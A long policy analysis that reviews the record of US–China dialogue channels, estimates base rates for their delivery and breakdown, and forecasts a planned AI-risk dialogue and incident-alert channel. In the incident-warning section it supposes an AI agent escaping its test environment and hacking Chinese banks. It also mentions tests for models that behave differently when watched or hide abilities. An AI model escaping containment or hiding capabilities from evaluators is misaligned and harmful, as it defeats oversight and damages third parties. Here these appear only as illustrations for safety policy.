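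All of these are outputs, and the contact list has the same weakness as the military hotline. In April 2025, new American tariffs set off a sharp fall in US government bond prices, and traders speculated that China, one of the largest foreign holders, was selling. A quick call between the two central banks and the Treasury could have been useful, but neither government has said whether anyone made one.

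The economic group mostly exchanged complaints and forecasts. American officials told the Chinese that their subsidized factories were producing far more than China could use. In April 2024 the two sides agreed to discuss "balanced growth" regularly. Four weeks later Biden announced a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars. The talks had not changed Chinese policy by then, and they had hardly had time to.

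### Commerce and export controls

Raimondo and China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, created two more channels in Beijing in August 2023. One was a commercial working group of officials and companies that was to meet twice a year, and did so in 2024, in Washington in April and Tianjin in September. Its published results were mainly lists of the subjects each side raised. For example, the Americans asked about rules on moving data out of China, and the Chinese complained about tariffs and sanctions.

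The other channel was set up to exchange information on how the two governments enforce export controls, and it met the day after it was announced. Raimondo said it would reduce misunderstanding of American policy but that she would not negotiate over national security. In October 2023 the United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2024 it added about 140 companies to its restricted list, and China banned exports to the United States of several metals that chipmakers use.

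The Americans had never offered to loosen the controls, so it would be unfair to call the exchange a failure because the controls grew. Outsiders can't tell whether it prevented any misunderstandings. A narrower purpose makes it easier for officials to say that a channel worked, but it can also make that harder for anyone else to check.

### What replaced the groups in 2025

The Treasury and Commerce groups stopped meeting when Trump returned to office in January 2025. Shambaugh and the other American leaders left, and their successors held no further rounds. China did not suspend the groups, and in January 2024 Vice Premier He Lifeng had told visiting American officials that both sides should continue to make good use of the financial group (Bloomberg, 2024).

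The two governments then went almost five months without a formal economic round. By April the United States had raised its new tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China had raised its own to 125 percent. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met He in Geneva on May 10 and 11, and each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. The White House called their joint statement the first on trade with China in many years.

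The Geneva statement also set up a mechanism for further talks under the same leaders. USTR's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026) lists the later meetings in London, Stockholm, Madrid, Kuala Lumpur, Paris and Seoul. Geneva, these six meetings and the September 2026 talks in New York and Washington make eight rounds in 16 months, which matches China's count.

This channel has survived disputes over trade, its own subject. Within three weeks of the Geneva talks, each government accused the other of breaking the deal. They repaired it in London. In October 2025, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. Both sides backed down at talks in Kuala Lumpur, and the presidents confirmed a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on October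 30.

A channel that deals directly with tariffs may be hard to give up while the tariffs are hurting both countries. By contrast, China lost little by suspending climate talks in 2022. But the tariff talks were partly repairing damage the two governments had just done to each other, so the number of rounds and deals overstates the benefit.

### The truce and its extension

China has suspended several trade measures under the truce but could quickly restore any of them. According to a Reuters report carried by gCaptain, *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026), China is holding back a 24 percent tariff on American goods while it continues to collect 10 percent. It has also suspended special port fees, some controls on critical minerals, and penalties against more than two dozen American firms.

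The truce was due to end on November 10, 2026. In May, Bessent was "not in a rush to extend it", while China's commerce ministry said an extension would benefit both countries, according to China Briefing's *US-China Relations in the Trump 2.0 Era* (2026). In September, the two governments extended the truce by two months, to January 10, 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted to see whether a bigger deal was possible but did not commit to one by the new date.

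The extension also depends on how the United States replaces some of its tariffs. After the Supreme Court struck down two sets of duties on China of 10 percent each, the administration began Section 301 investigations to replace them. Bessent thought Beijing would accept replacement tariffs "as long as they don't go higher". Wei Liang of the Middlebury Institute said the investigations were "less insulting to China" because they covered many countries (Seth 2026, *US tariff probe unlikely to derail fall Xi-Trump meeting*).

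The duties of 15 to 20 percent that the administration proposed in late November may test this. A 20 percent duty would match what the court removed, and a further duty from the other investigation would push the total above that level. China has said it will adjust its own measures in response to Washington's actions, so the truce could end without either side leaving the talks.

### The Boards of Trade and Investment

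At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to create two permanent bodies. The White House said that the Board of Trade would manage trade in "non-sensitive goods" and that the Board of Investment would be a forum for discussing investment. A month later, USTR was still asking the public how often the Board of Trade should meet. In July the two sides had yet to settle that board's structure and functions, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026).

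USTR repeats in its notice that the old dialogues failed, then proposes a new one, the Board of Trade, which would work with China's economic system as it is rather than try to reform it as the old ones did. USTR calls the board an "adapter" between two economies that work differently. Each government would lower tariffs on an equal value of goods and then watch what happens to trade.

The first package covers about $30 billion of goods from each country. The American tariff cuts would apply to products such as toys and home appliances, and the Chinese cuts to farm goods, medical devices and coal. That $30 billion is a small part of what the United States buys from China, but more than a quarter of the goods it sold there in 2025.

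Official accounts differ on how firm the promise is. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of trade council* (2026) says that the two sides agreed in September to reduce the tariffs. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) says only that they agreed to discuss reducing them. Li's *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reports both versions from China's commerce ministry. By the method GAO used for the trade commission, this might count as one Chinese commitment in September and another when the two sides settle the details.

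The Board of Trade first met on November 13, by video. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026), but they changed no tariffs (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026). Afterwards, on November 23 and 24, the Board's agricultural working group met in Beijing, ahead of its end-of-year deadline, and discussed market access and regulation (People's Daily Online, *China, U.S. hold first agricultural working group meeting under Board of Trade*, 2026).

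Six months after the presidents announced it, the Board of Trade had held one meeting and lowered no tariffs. That is slow, but the two governments have published lists of products, which outsiders can use to check progress. The Board of Investment has produced even less that anyone can measure.

Trivium China (2026), a consultancy, thought the Board of Trade could settle disputes without a summit for each round. So far the presidents have still handled much of this themselves, meeting three times in 2026. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from those meetings. The Board also doesn't cover the hardest subjects. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the Shenzhen meeting.

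### What two cases can show

The working groups of 2023 met far more often than the dialogues of 2017. Their narrow design may explain this, but the restarts also differed in the presidents, the negotiators and the direction of tariffs. With only two cases and at least four differences between them, we cannot tell from the number of meetings which difference mattered.

Tariffs are the biggest problem for comparing the two restarts. The 2017 dialogues met as Washington was preparing a tariff war, while Biden mostly kept the tariffs he had inherited. The 2023 working groups might have collapsed just as fast in 2018, and the four 2017 dialogues might have lasted for years under Biden. Tariffs also make it hard to judge the channel that followed. Even the American negotiators at USTR credit tariffs, not talks, for the fall in the US goods deficit with China to $202 billion in 2025.

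The change of government in 2025 makes it impossible to know how long the working groups would have lasted. They were still meeting regularly a month before Biden left office, so they had not begun to fade as the 2017 dialogues did. But they had also never faced a serious crisis. At most, their record shows that small groups of officials can keep a regular schedule while both leaderships want them to.

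Comparing the channels within the second restart is more informative, because it holds the presidents and the timing constant. The two governments revived or created several channels in 2023, and all of them went through the same change of US administration in January 2025. The economic, financial, commercial and climate groups lapsed. The maritime talks continued, and so did drug cooperation, partly through new groups.

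The new administration's priorities explain this pattern better than narrowness does. Trump cared a great deal about fentanyl and not at all about climate cooperation, and the Pentagon still had ships and aircraft near China. The financial group was about as technical as a channel can be, but it had no comparable champion in the administration, even though a financial crisis could hurt both countries badly.

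Keeping the same people in place may help too, but it was not enough on its own. He Lifeng has led China's economic talks since 2023, across two American presidencies, but he could not keep the working groups going when the Americans stopped coming. He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer have all stayed in their posts since Geneva, so nobody knows yet whether their channel could survive the departure of any of them.

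## How often the dialogues delivered and how often they broke off

A base rate is how often something happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. A forecaster can use the base rate as a starting estimate for a new case. Two people who agree on every fact about the US–China dialogues can still get different base rates if they count different dialogues.

The existing datasets mostly record promises, contacts or events rather than the channels themselves. GAO's inventory and the spreadsheets of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy list promises. *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (Kan 2014) covers military contacts and crises since 1993, and USC's *Exchange Database* lists individual exchanges. The largest dataset, Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database*, contains about 1.77 million events since 1979, each scored from −10 for conflict to +10 for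 cooperation. But a channel that quietly stops meeting produces no event, so even this dataset can easily miss its end.

The table covers 12 channels with some public evidence about their results, including evidence of failure. It counts the two economic dialogues of 2006 and 2009 as one channel and the four parts of the Comprehensive Dialogue as another.

| Channel | Start | First interruption | Cause | Resumed | Ended for good | Best-documented outcome | Evidence of an additional effect |
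|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade commission | 1983 | June 1989 | Tiananmen killings | 1992 | 2017 | China dropped redundant recall rules | Weak |
| Human Rights Dialogue | 1990 | Mid-1995 | Taiwan president's US visit | Late 1997 | 2016 | Early releases of listed prisoners | Moderate |
| Maritime agreement | 1998 | May 1999 | Belgrade embassy bombing | 2000 | Open | Fewer risky intercepts after late 2023 | Weak |
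| Strategic Economic Dialogue and its successor | 2006 | 2017 | New US administration | No | 2017 | Reactors converted to safer fuel | Moderate |
| First climate group | 2013 | 2017 | New US administration | No | 2017 | Global agreement to cut HFCs | Moderate |
| Cyber working group | 2013 | May 2014 | US indictment of Chinese officers | No | 2014 | None | None |
| Cybercrime dialogue | 2015 | 2017 | New US administration | No | 2017 | Fewer detected break-ins | Weak |
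| Comprehensive Dialogue | 2017 | 2018 | Tariff war | No | 2018 | China admitted American beef | Weak |
| Second climate group | 2021 | August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Late 2023 | 2025 | China's 2035 target covers all greenhouse gases | Weak |
| Treasury working groups | 2023 | 2025 | New US administration | No | 2025 | None | None |
| Counternarcotics Working Group | 2024 | None reported | – | – | Open | Earlier controls on fentanyl precursors | Moderate |
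| Economic and trade consultations | 2025 | None | – | – | Open | Each side cut tariffs by 115 points | Strong |

Some of these entries are judgment calls. The Congressional Research Service reports that Beijing had suspended talks "on a range of issues" by mid-June 1995. It does not name human rights, but contacts on that subject stopped at the same time. *Of Dialogues and Prisoner Lists* (Kamm, 2023) dates the start of the human rights dialogue to 1991 instead of 1990.

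It can also be hard to tell a postponement from an ending. In October 2018 China pulled out of a round of the security talks, and The Diplomat's *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) declared the talks over. The round took place on November 9, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The table leaves out this delay and the maritime session of 2020, which China skipped because the two sides had not settled the agenda, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*.

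### Channels with at least one result

By a loose definition, a channel delivered if something improved in the area it covered while it was open, or if one of its promises later came true, whatever the cause. Ten of the 12 channels (83 percent) meet this definition. A strict definition also requires evidence that the channel probably changed what happened or when. Only five channels (42 percent), those rated moderate or strong, meet it.

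The strict figure depends on a few close calls. The two presidents made the HFC compromise themselves, and the climate group only followed it up. The estimate that talks sped up the fentanyl controls rests on two cases. Without those two channels, the strict figure falls to three of 12, or 25 percent. If both are kept and the third-hand report about recall rules is accepted as evidence, it rises to six of 12, or 50 percent.

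Even if every rating is right, 12 cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95 percent Wilson interval, the usual choice for a sample this small, runs from 19 to 68 percent on the strict definition and from 55 to 95 percent on the loose one.

Both definitions also favor old and broad forums, which had more chances to produce at least one result. The trade commission, for example, meets the loose definition because it produced one set of recall rules in more than 30 years.

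### Interruptions within four years

Nine of the channels began by 2021, early enough to be followed for a full four years. Six of the nine (67 percent, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 88 percent) stopped within their first four years: the maritime talks, both climate groups, both cyber channels and the Comprehensive Dialogue. Only the maritime talks resumed for long. The other five ended for good within those four years.

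This count leaves out the three newest channels, even the Treasury groups, which have already lapsed. Counting young channels only if they have failed would make the rate look worse than it is.

### Interruptions per year

Another way to estimate the risk is to divide the number of suspensions and lapses by the years the channels were open.

| Channel | Years open | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| Trade commission | 31 | 2 |
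| Maritime agreement | 25 | 5 |
| Human Rights Dialogue | 16 | 5 |
| Strategic Economic Dialogue and its successor | 10 | 1 |
| First climate group | 4 | 1 |
| Counternarcotics Working Group | 3 | 0 |
| Second climate group | 2 | 2 |
| Comprehensive Dialogue | 1.5 | 1 |
| Economic and trade consultations | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cyber working group | 1 | 1 |
| Cybercrime dialogue | 1 | 1 |
| Treasury working groups | 1 | 1 |
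| Total | 97 | 20 |

Twenty stops in 97 years is 0.206 a year, or about one every five years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a channel runs for *t* years without a stop is e^(−0.206*t*), which is 44 percent for four years.

The risk of a stop varies by channel. The three oldest channels account for 72 of the 97 years and stopped 12 times, or once every six years. The other nine stopped eight times in 25 years, or about once every three. At that higher rate, a channel has a 28 percent chance of going four years without a stop, which is close to the one-third of channels that did so in the direct count.

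A new channel probably has more in common with those nine than with the long-lived channels, which are unusual because nobody ended them.

### Twenty stops from 14 events

These calculations treat each stop as a separate piece of evidence, but half of the stops shared a cause with another. The change of administration in 2017 stopped four of the channels in the table. The Belgrade bombing of 1999, Pelosi's visit in August 2022 and the change of administration in 2025 stopped two each. The other ten each had a separate cause, so 14 events caused the 20 stops.

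Four channels that stop for the same reason provide little more evidence for a forecast than one would. A common correction is to square the total number of stops and divide by the sum of the squared cluster sizes, which gives 400 ÷ (16 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 10), or about 10.5. The 20 stops therefore carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones, which widens the ranges.

| Period | Chance of no stop | Range if stops were independent | Range allowing for shared causes |
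|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 81% | 73–88% | 69–90% |
| 2 years | 66% | 53–78% | 47–82% |
| 4 years | 44% | 28–60% | 22–67% |
| 10 years | 13% | 4–28% | 2–36% |

Leaving out the four stops that followed the 2017 inauguration would raise the four-year figure from 44 to 52 percent.

Shared causes also make extra channels less of a safeguard than they seem. If five channels each had an independent 44 percent chance of lasting four years, the chance of losing all five would be about 6 percent. But of the five channels in the table that were open in early 2017, four stopped within months.

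### What changes when the unit changes

Between their first and last days, the 12 channels were open about 84 percent of the time, but two-thirds of them stopped within four years. The first figure is more favorable because a few long-lived channels account for most of the years.

The record looks even better when counted by promise. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue alone produced nearly 1,000 promises, and its auditors concluded that China had kept "the vast majority". An average across all promises would therefore mostly reflect that one forum. The cyber working group failed completely, but it made so few promises that it would hardly change the average.

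The share of channels that stopped within four years also depends on whether related channels are split or combined. It rises from 67 percent to 75 percent (nine of 12) if the four parts of the Comprehensive Dialogue are counted separately.

The choice of cases could matter more than any of this. The 12 cases are mostly famous ones and make up a small share of all the dialogues. According to a Brookings Institution paper (Hass 2020), the two governments had roughly 100 active channels by the later Obama years, on subjects from disability rights to nuclear security. ThePrint's *With some 100 cancelled meetings and talks, US-China ties sink* gives the same number for early 2017 and reports that almost all of them had ended by the late summer of 2020. On that evidence, the typical channel was much more fragile than the famous ones. But nearly all of them ended under one administration, so they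 don't count as 100 independent failures.

Other omitted cases point the opposite way. The yearly Defense Policy Coordination Talks began in 2005, and Beijing did not call them off until August 2022, the South China Morning Post reports. They resumed in January 2024, according to ABC News' *US-China military leaders hold routine talks to discuss South China Sea tensions*. Adding them to the table would raise the four-year figure from 44 to about 48 percent.

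A channel can also weaken in ways that don't count as an interruption. *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren't Talking Much Anymore* (Haenle, 2021) reports that military exchanges fell from 41 in 2014 to fewer than 20 a year under Trump. According to Kamm, China also kept lowering the rank of the officials it sent to human rights dialogues with Western governments, from vice minister to deputy director general.

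### Channels that leave no record

Some useful contacts take place out of public view. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not going to attack. The public learned of the calls only months later. The maritime session that China skipped was due at about the same time, so the public record showed a failed dialogue even though a private channel was working.

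Haenle, who worked on China at the White House in 2009, says that direct talks with the Chinese military helped settle the *Impeccable* incident that year. He argues that people remember the crises where communication broke down because the incidents that officers resolve quietly stay out of the headlines. This bias is real, but nobody knows how large it is. Haenle's argument is also convenient for anyone defending a channel that has produced few visible results.

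Several technical channels kept meeting but drew little attention. By 2012 the two governments' joint commission on science had met 14 times, and a law enforcement group that handled fugitives and human smuggling was planning its tenth session, according to a list of results in "The World and Japan" Database (2012). Thornton told The China Project that police from the two countries had solved some child pornography cases together. A drug intelligence group that began in 2002 was still meeting in 2026.

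These groups suggest that the table understates how much the dialogues delivered. They are weaker evidence of how often dialogues broke off, because a group that has stopped meeting is even easier to overlook than one that still meets.

### Causes and culprits

| Cause | Events | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| New US administration | 2 (2017, 2025) | 6 |
| Taiwan | 4 (1995, 2008, 2010, 2022) | 5 |
| Human rights | 4 (1989, 2004, 2014, 2016) | 4 |
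| Military incidents | 2 (1999, 2001) | 3 |
| Indictments | 1 (2014) | 1 |
| Tariffs | 1 (2018) | 1 |

China was responsible for ten of the 20 stops and the United States for nine. Responsibility for the remaining one, the 2016 break in the human rights dialogue, is still disputed, and Kamm has attributed it to each government at different times.

American halts to the dialogues were more often permanent than Chinese ones. China halted channels ten times, and in nine of those cases the channel reopened, typically after about a year and a half. The exception was the cyber working group. Seven of the nine American halts were permanent. Washington was mainly responsible for ending seven of the nine channels that have closed for good, although Xi agreed to the 2017 redesign.

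This difference makes sense. Beijing usually halts a channel in protest and can reopen it when the quarrel cools, whereas a new American administration drops channels because it does not want them.

Still, changes of administration stop dialogues less often than the table suggests. The White House has changed parties six times since 1983, and only the two changes that brought in Trump stopped any of these channels. Obama merged and enlarged the dialogues he inherited. When Biden took office there was little left to stop, but according to SVMI's *U.S. Extends Trump-Era Halt to Economic Dialogue With China*, he did not hurry to restore the economic dialogue.

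The table has no row for disappointment with results because it mostly took effect through these changes. Hass writes that the first Trump administration thought its predecessors had been "suckers" for endless talks that delivered nothing. The clearest case, which is not in the table, is a semi-official dialogue on nuclear weapons that brought together officials and scholars. According to CGSR, the Pentagon spent about $5 million on it over 15 years, then stopped funding it in 2019 because Chinese participation was declining and Beijing would not agree to official talks.

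Critics' disappointment with past dialogues was often justified, but how much a channel delivered does not explain whether it survived. The first climate group had one of the better records and lapsed anyway, while the maritime talks continued with almost no demonstrable results.

American sanctions gave Beijing a reason to refuse some meetings and to help less with fentanyl, but they did not permanently close any of the 12 channels.

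### Which designs did better

Officials and researchers often recommend channels with a narrow subject, domestic groups that want their results, and promises that outsiders can check. The next table shows how many channels met the strict definition of delivery with and without each feature.

| Feature | Delivered, with it | Delivered, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | 3 of 8 | 2 of 4 |
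| Strong domestic backers | 2 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Checkable promises | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |

Narrow channels did no better than the four broad ones (the trade commission, the two economic dialogues counted together, the Comprehensive Dialogue and the 2025 trade consultations). They also broke off more often, 16 times in 53 years against four times in 44. This does not show that narrowness causes breakdowns, because most of the 16 were in talks on human rights and maritime safety, where Beijing could protest with little to lose. The broad channels dealt largely with trade, which China left off its list of suspensions in 2022.

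The evidence that domestic backers help dialogues deliver is better than the table suggests. Only half of the channels with the strongest backers delivered (these were the two climate groups, the Treasury groups and the trade consultations). But domestic support can vary between promises within the same channel. The HFC cuts had domestic support and outlasted Biden's 2035 climate target, which lacked it. Hass likewise found that results varied with how much groups in both countries needed and wanted them.

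Responsible Statecraft's *The evidence is in* (2021) credits the success of the Strategic and Economic Dialogue to high-level support and a yearly deadline. Both probably helped. But the four dialogues of 2017 also had cabinet-level leaders and planned to meet every year, and only one met twice.

The largest gap is between checkable promises, 60 percent of which were delivered, and other promises, at 29 percent. If checkability made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large in favor of checkable promises nearly one time in three. The comparison also unfairly favors checkable promises, because a result is easier to verify when the promise says exactly what to look for. China missed the most checkable promise of all, the Phase One purchase target, though that target did not come from a standing channel.

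## How far the record applies to a channel on AI risk

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials from the two countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The United States sent technology specialists, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a delegation that included officials from several technical ministries. The Americans wanted to discuss how AI systems might fail or help people do harm, but Yang's job was to manage relations with the United States. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

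That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the statement required no change in US policy. Outsiders cannot see whether the Chinese government changed anything as a result.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and officials planned a meeting for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials met in New York on the weekend of September 20, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The Americans left export controls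 on chips out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

Within a week the two presidents had agreed to a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a communication channel for incidents. The American and Chinese accounts match on both points, unlike their accounts of the farm purchases announced in May. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it artificial intelligence throughout. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American fact sheet does not define an incident.

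A first round may already have taken place, depending on what counts as one. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that China's commerce ministry described the New York talks as the first dialogue on AI, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Both governments then called the November meeting the "next" one. It is unclear whether that meeting happened. On November 24, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a photo caption in an article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described it as scheduled.

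Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech on November 10. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

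After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the pledge more narrowly, as covering only "major" military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the promise will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

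The leaders of the two delegations, Bessent and He, are of similar rank. That was not clearly true in Geneva, where the two sides sent people with different jobs. But Bessent and He are both economic officials, so the dialogue will need specialists below them, and neither government has named any.

### Warning each other about incidents

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and breaks into computers at Chinese banks. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States. Without a warning, they may reasonably conclude that the US government ordered it. A message within the hour, with technical details that help the banks block the agent, could limit the damage and prevent retaliation.

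The nearest precedents are the defense telephone link, the email link for satellite collisions and the list of contacts for a financial crisis. The two governments set up the telephone and email links within months of agreeing to them in principle, but calls and emails later went unanswered.

An AI alert is more like a satellite warning than a call between defense ministers. The sender passes on a fact, and the recipient can act on it without negotiating or getting permission to reply. This is a reason to expect AI alerts to work somewhat better than the military lines have, if the Chinese contact can forward them to the banks without first asking the party leadership.

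But an explanation of a cyberattack is harder to check than a satellite's position. Beijing might suspect that an alert about a runaway agent was a cover for American espionage. The alert would be more convincing if it included the agent's code or a list of the computers it was using. In 2016 the two countries planned a similar exchange of information about malware, but its results are unknown.

### Exchanging methods of testing

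Developers test a model before release to find out, for example, whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The two governments could compare these testing methods without revealing how either country builds its models.

The closest precedent is the Clean Energy Research Center, where the two sides shared battery test data but American participants rarely shared technology they already owned. AI companies, which compete more directly, will probably be at least as careful.

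Testing also raises a secrecy problem that batteries did not, because a good test of whether a model can help with a weapon contains questions and answers about how to make that weapon. The most valuable tests are therefore the ones that governments have most reason to keep secret. The two sides can more easily exchange general advice, such as how long to test a model or how to detect that it is hiding an ability, but researchers already publish much of this, and exchanging published methods would have little additional effect.

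The climate group's workshops on vehicle standards probably helped Chinese regulators with rules they were already planning. A channel on AI could help in the same way if Chinese regulators want to require a certain kind of test but don't yet know how to run it. It is less likely to help US regulators this way, because Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

### Promising restraint

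The Shenzhen pledge resembles the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, which held for two or three years at most. Both apply equally to the two countries, and neither has a means of verification or a penalty for violations. Unlike the Shenzhen pledge, the 2015 promise had a published text.

It was also easier to check, because security companies can count the break-ins they detect. An outsider who sees a missile launched cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision, approved the computer's recommendation in two seconds, or had no part in it. Either government could violate the pledge for years without the other finding out.

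Both governments have better incentives to keep this pledge than they had with hacking, because Chinese companies profited from stolen designs, while generals in both countries presumably want to control their own weapons. Bessent made a version of this argument when he said that the pledge had nothing to do with competition. The argument is mostly right about nuclear weapons but weaker for air defense or drone warfare, where the side that waits for a human decision may lose. Where the incentives are good, the pledge adds little, because both governments would have kept humans involved anyway.

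### Why AI may be harder than the older subjects

In most of the earlier channels, officials discussed things they controlled and knew about, such as the location of their own navy's ships. The US government does not automatically know what has gone wrong inside an AI company, and the company may hesitate to report an incident that could bring lawsuits or embarrass it before a product launch. An alert channel between governments can work no faster than the reporting inside each country. A California law signed in 2025 gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to a state office, which may be fast enough for a regulator compiling statistics but is too slow for warning a Chinese bank.

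AI also changes faster than the dialogues have usually moved. The second climate group took two years to get started. If an AI group took as long, developers would have released several generations of models before it began, and its first agenda would be out of date. Annual rounds suit a subject like refrigerant gases much better than AI, where a test can stop being informative within months.

China raised US export controls in Geneva, and Washington has expanded them since. On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. The summit and the military pledge went ahead anyway. This is encouraging, but one case is not enough to conclude that Beijing will keep export controls separate from dialogue. Bessent said that Chinese companies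 were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under license, so the controls may have hurt less than they once did.

An indictment could do more damage to the channel than a chip rule, as the end of the cyber working group showed. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American complaints about AI theft are already common. Prosecutors could bring charges at any time without consulting the officials who run the dialogue.

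### Estimates for the three tasks

The Geneva talks belong in the reference class too. Adding them as a thirteenth channel, with one lapse and no demonstrated effect, lowers the strict delivery rate from 42 to 38 percent. It also lowers the chance of four years without a stop from 44 to 42 percent.

The estimates below start from those figures, but they are judgments, and any of them could easily be off by 15 points. "Additional effect" has the same strict meaning as before, so a published list of contacts does not count.

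| Task | In operation by the end of 2027 | Four years without a stop, once started | Additional effect within four years, once started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of incidents | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Exchange of testing methods | 70% | 35% | 30% |
| Promise of restraint in an agreed text | 35% | 25% | 10% |

The warning channel is likely to start because both presidents have agreed to it and it requires little more than names and addresses. It should last longer than most channels, since a government protesting about something else tends to ignore a warning line rather than abolish it. For the same reason, its survival would be weak evidence that it works. The estimate for its effect is well below the base rate because none of the three precedents has a public record of helping in an emergency, and because a company, an American agency and a Chinese official would all have to act quickly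 for a warning to help.

A workshop is an easy way to start exchanging test methods, but the exchange is harder to sustain because officials have to keep attending. The Treasury's financial group was similarly technical, and it lapsed as soon as it lost its American leaders. The estimated effect of exchanging test methods is the highest of the three, partly because developers in both countries need better tests for their own purposes. It is still below the base rate because so much of the useful material is either already public or too sensitive to share.

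A written promise of restraint is the least likely outcome. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The administration could sign a two-country promise without contradicting its opposition to global rules, but its general attitude is a reason to think this unlikely.

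From these figures, the chance that at least one of the three tasks has an additional effect is probably close to one in three. It would be 39 percent if the tasks were independent, but the same quarrel could stop all three.

The advantages of placing the dialogue under the trade consultations are that Beijing left trade off its list of suspensions in 2022 and that the current trade channel has recovered from several disputes. But if the tariff truce collapses, the AI talks may end too, and Bessent and He have many other things to negotiate when they meet.

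The next change of president comes in January 2029. If the dialogue stops at the same rates as past channels, it has a 48 to 62 percent chance of getting that far without a stop. After that, its survival will depend on whether the new administration wants it. The dialogue is more likely to continue if American companies and the Pentagon already find it useful by then than if only Bessent cares about it.

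### Proposals for the design

Godek and Elmgren have the most detailed plan. They propose a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with subgroups that include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry. The group would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterward. Existing military channels would handle military AI in the physical world.

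Starting with definitions makes sense. The two governments have set up an incident channel without saying what an incident is, and similar vagueness has made it impossible to tell whether China is keeping its $17 billion farm pledge. Definitions are also achievable, since scholars from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, who have held unofficial talks on AI since 2019, have compiled a joint glossary. But officials could easily spend a year on vocabulary. They could avoid this by agreeing on a few examples that would require an alert, such as an AI agent attacking computers in the other country, and leaving the general definition for later.

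Including companies is the best-supported part of the plan, because they have the information. The research center shows that companies will take part if they know in advance who will own the results. It also suggests that they will hold back their best technology, so the plan should not depend on their sharing it.

The US–Soviet naval agreement is a good precedent for reviews after an incident, because officers from the two navies reviewed incidents every year. The US–China maritime agreement is a more doubtful model, because the two militaries took more than five months to hold a special meeting after the Hainan collision. A rule that the two sides meet within, say, 14 days of any alert would be an improvement, though China could still refuse to come.

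Godek and Elmgren's case for a narrow scope has less support. Narrow channels have produced results no more often than broad ones and have broken off more often. There is still a practical argument for a narrow scope here, since officials trying to define an incident will get further if they don't also have to negotiate about chips. The Americans took this approach in New York. But it limits what a dialogue can achieve, because Beijing wants to discuss chips more than anything else. In the drug talks, China acted when it could get something in return, so a dialogue that excludes everything China wants may get little from it.

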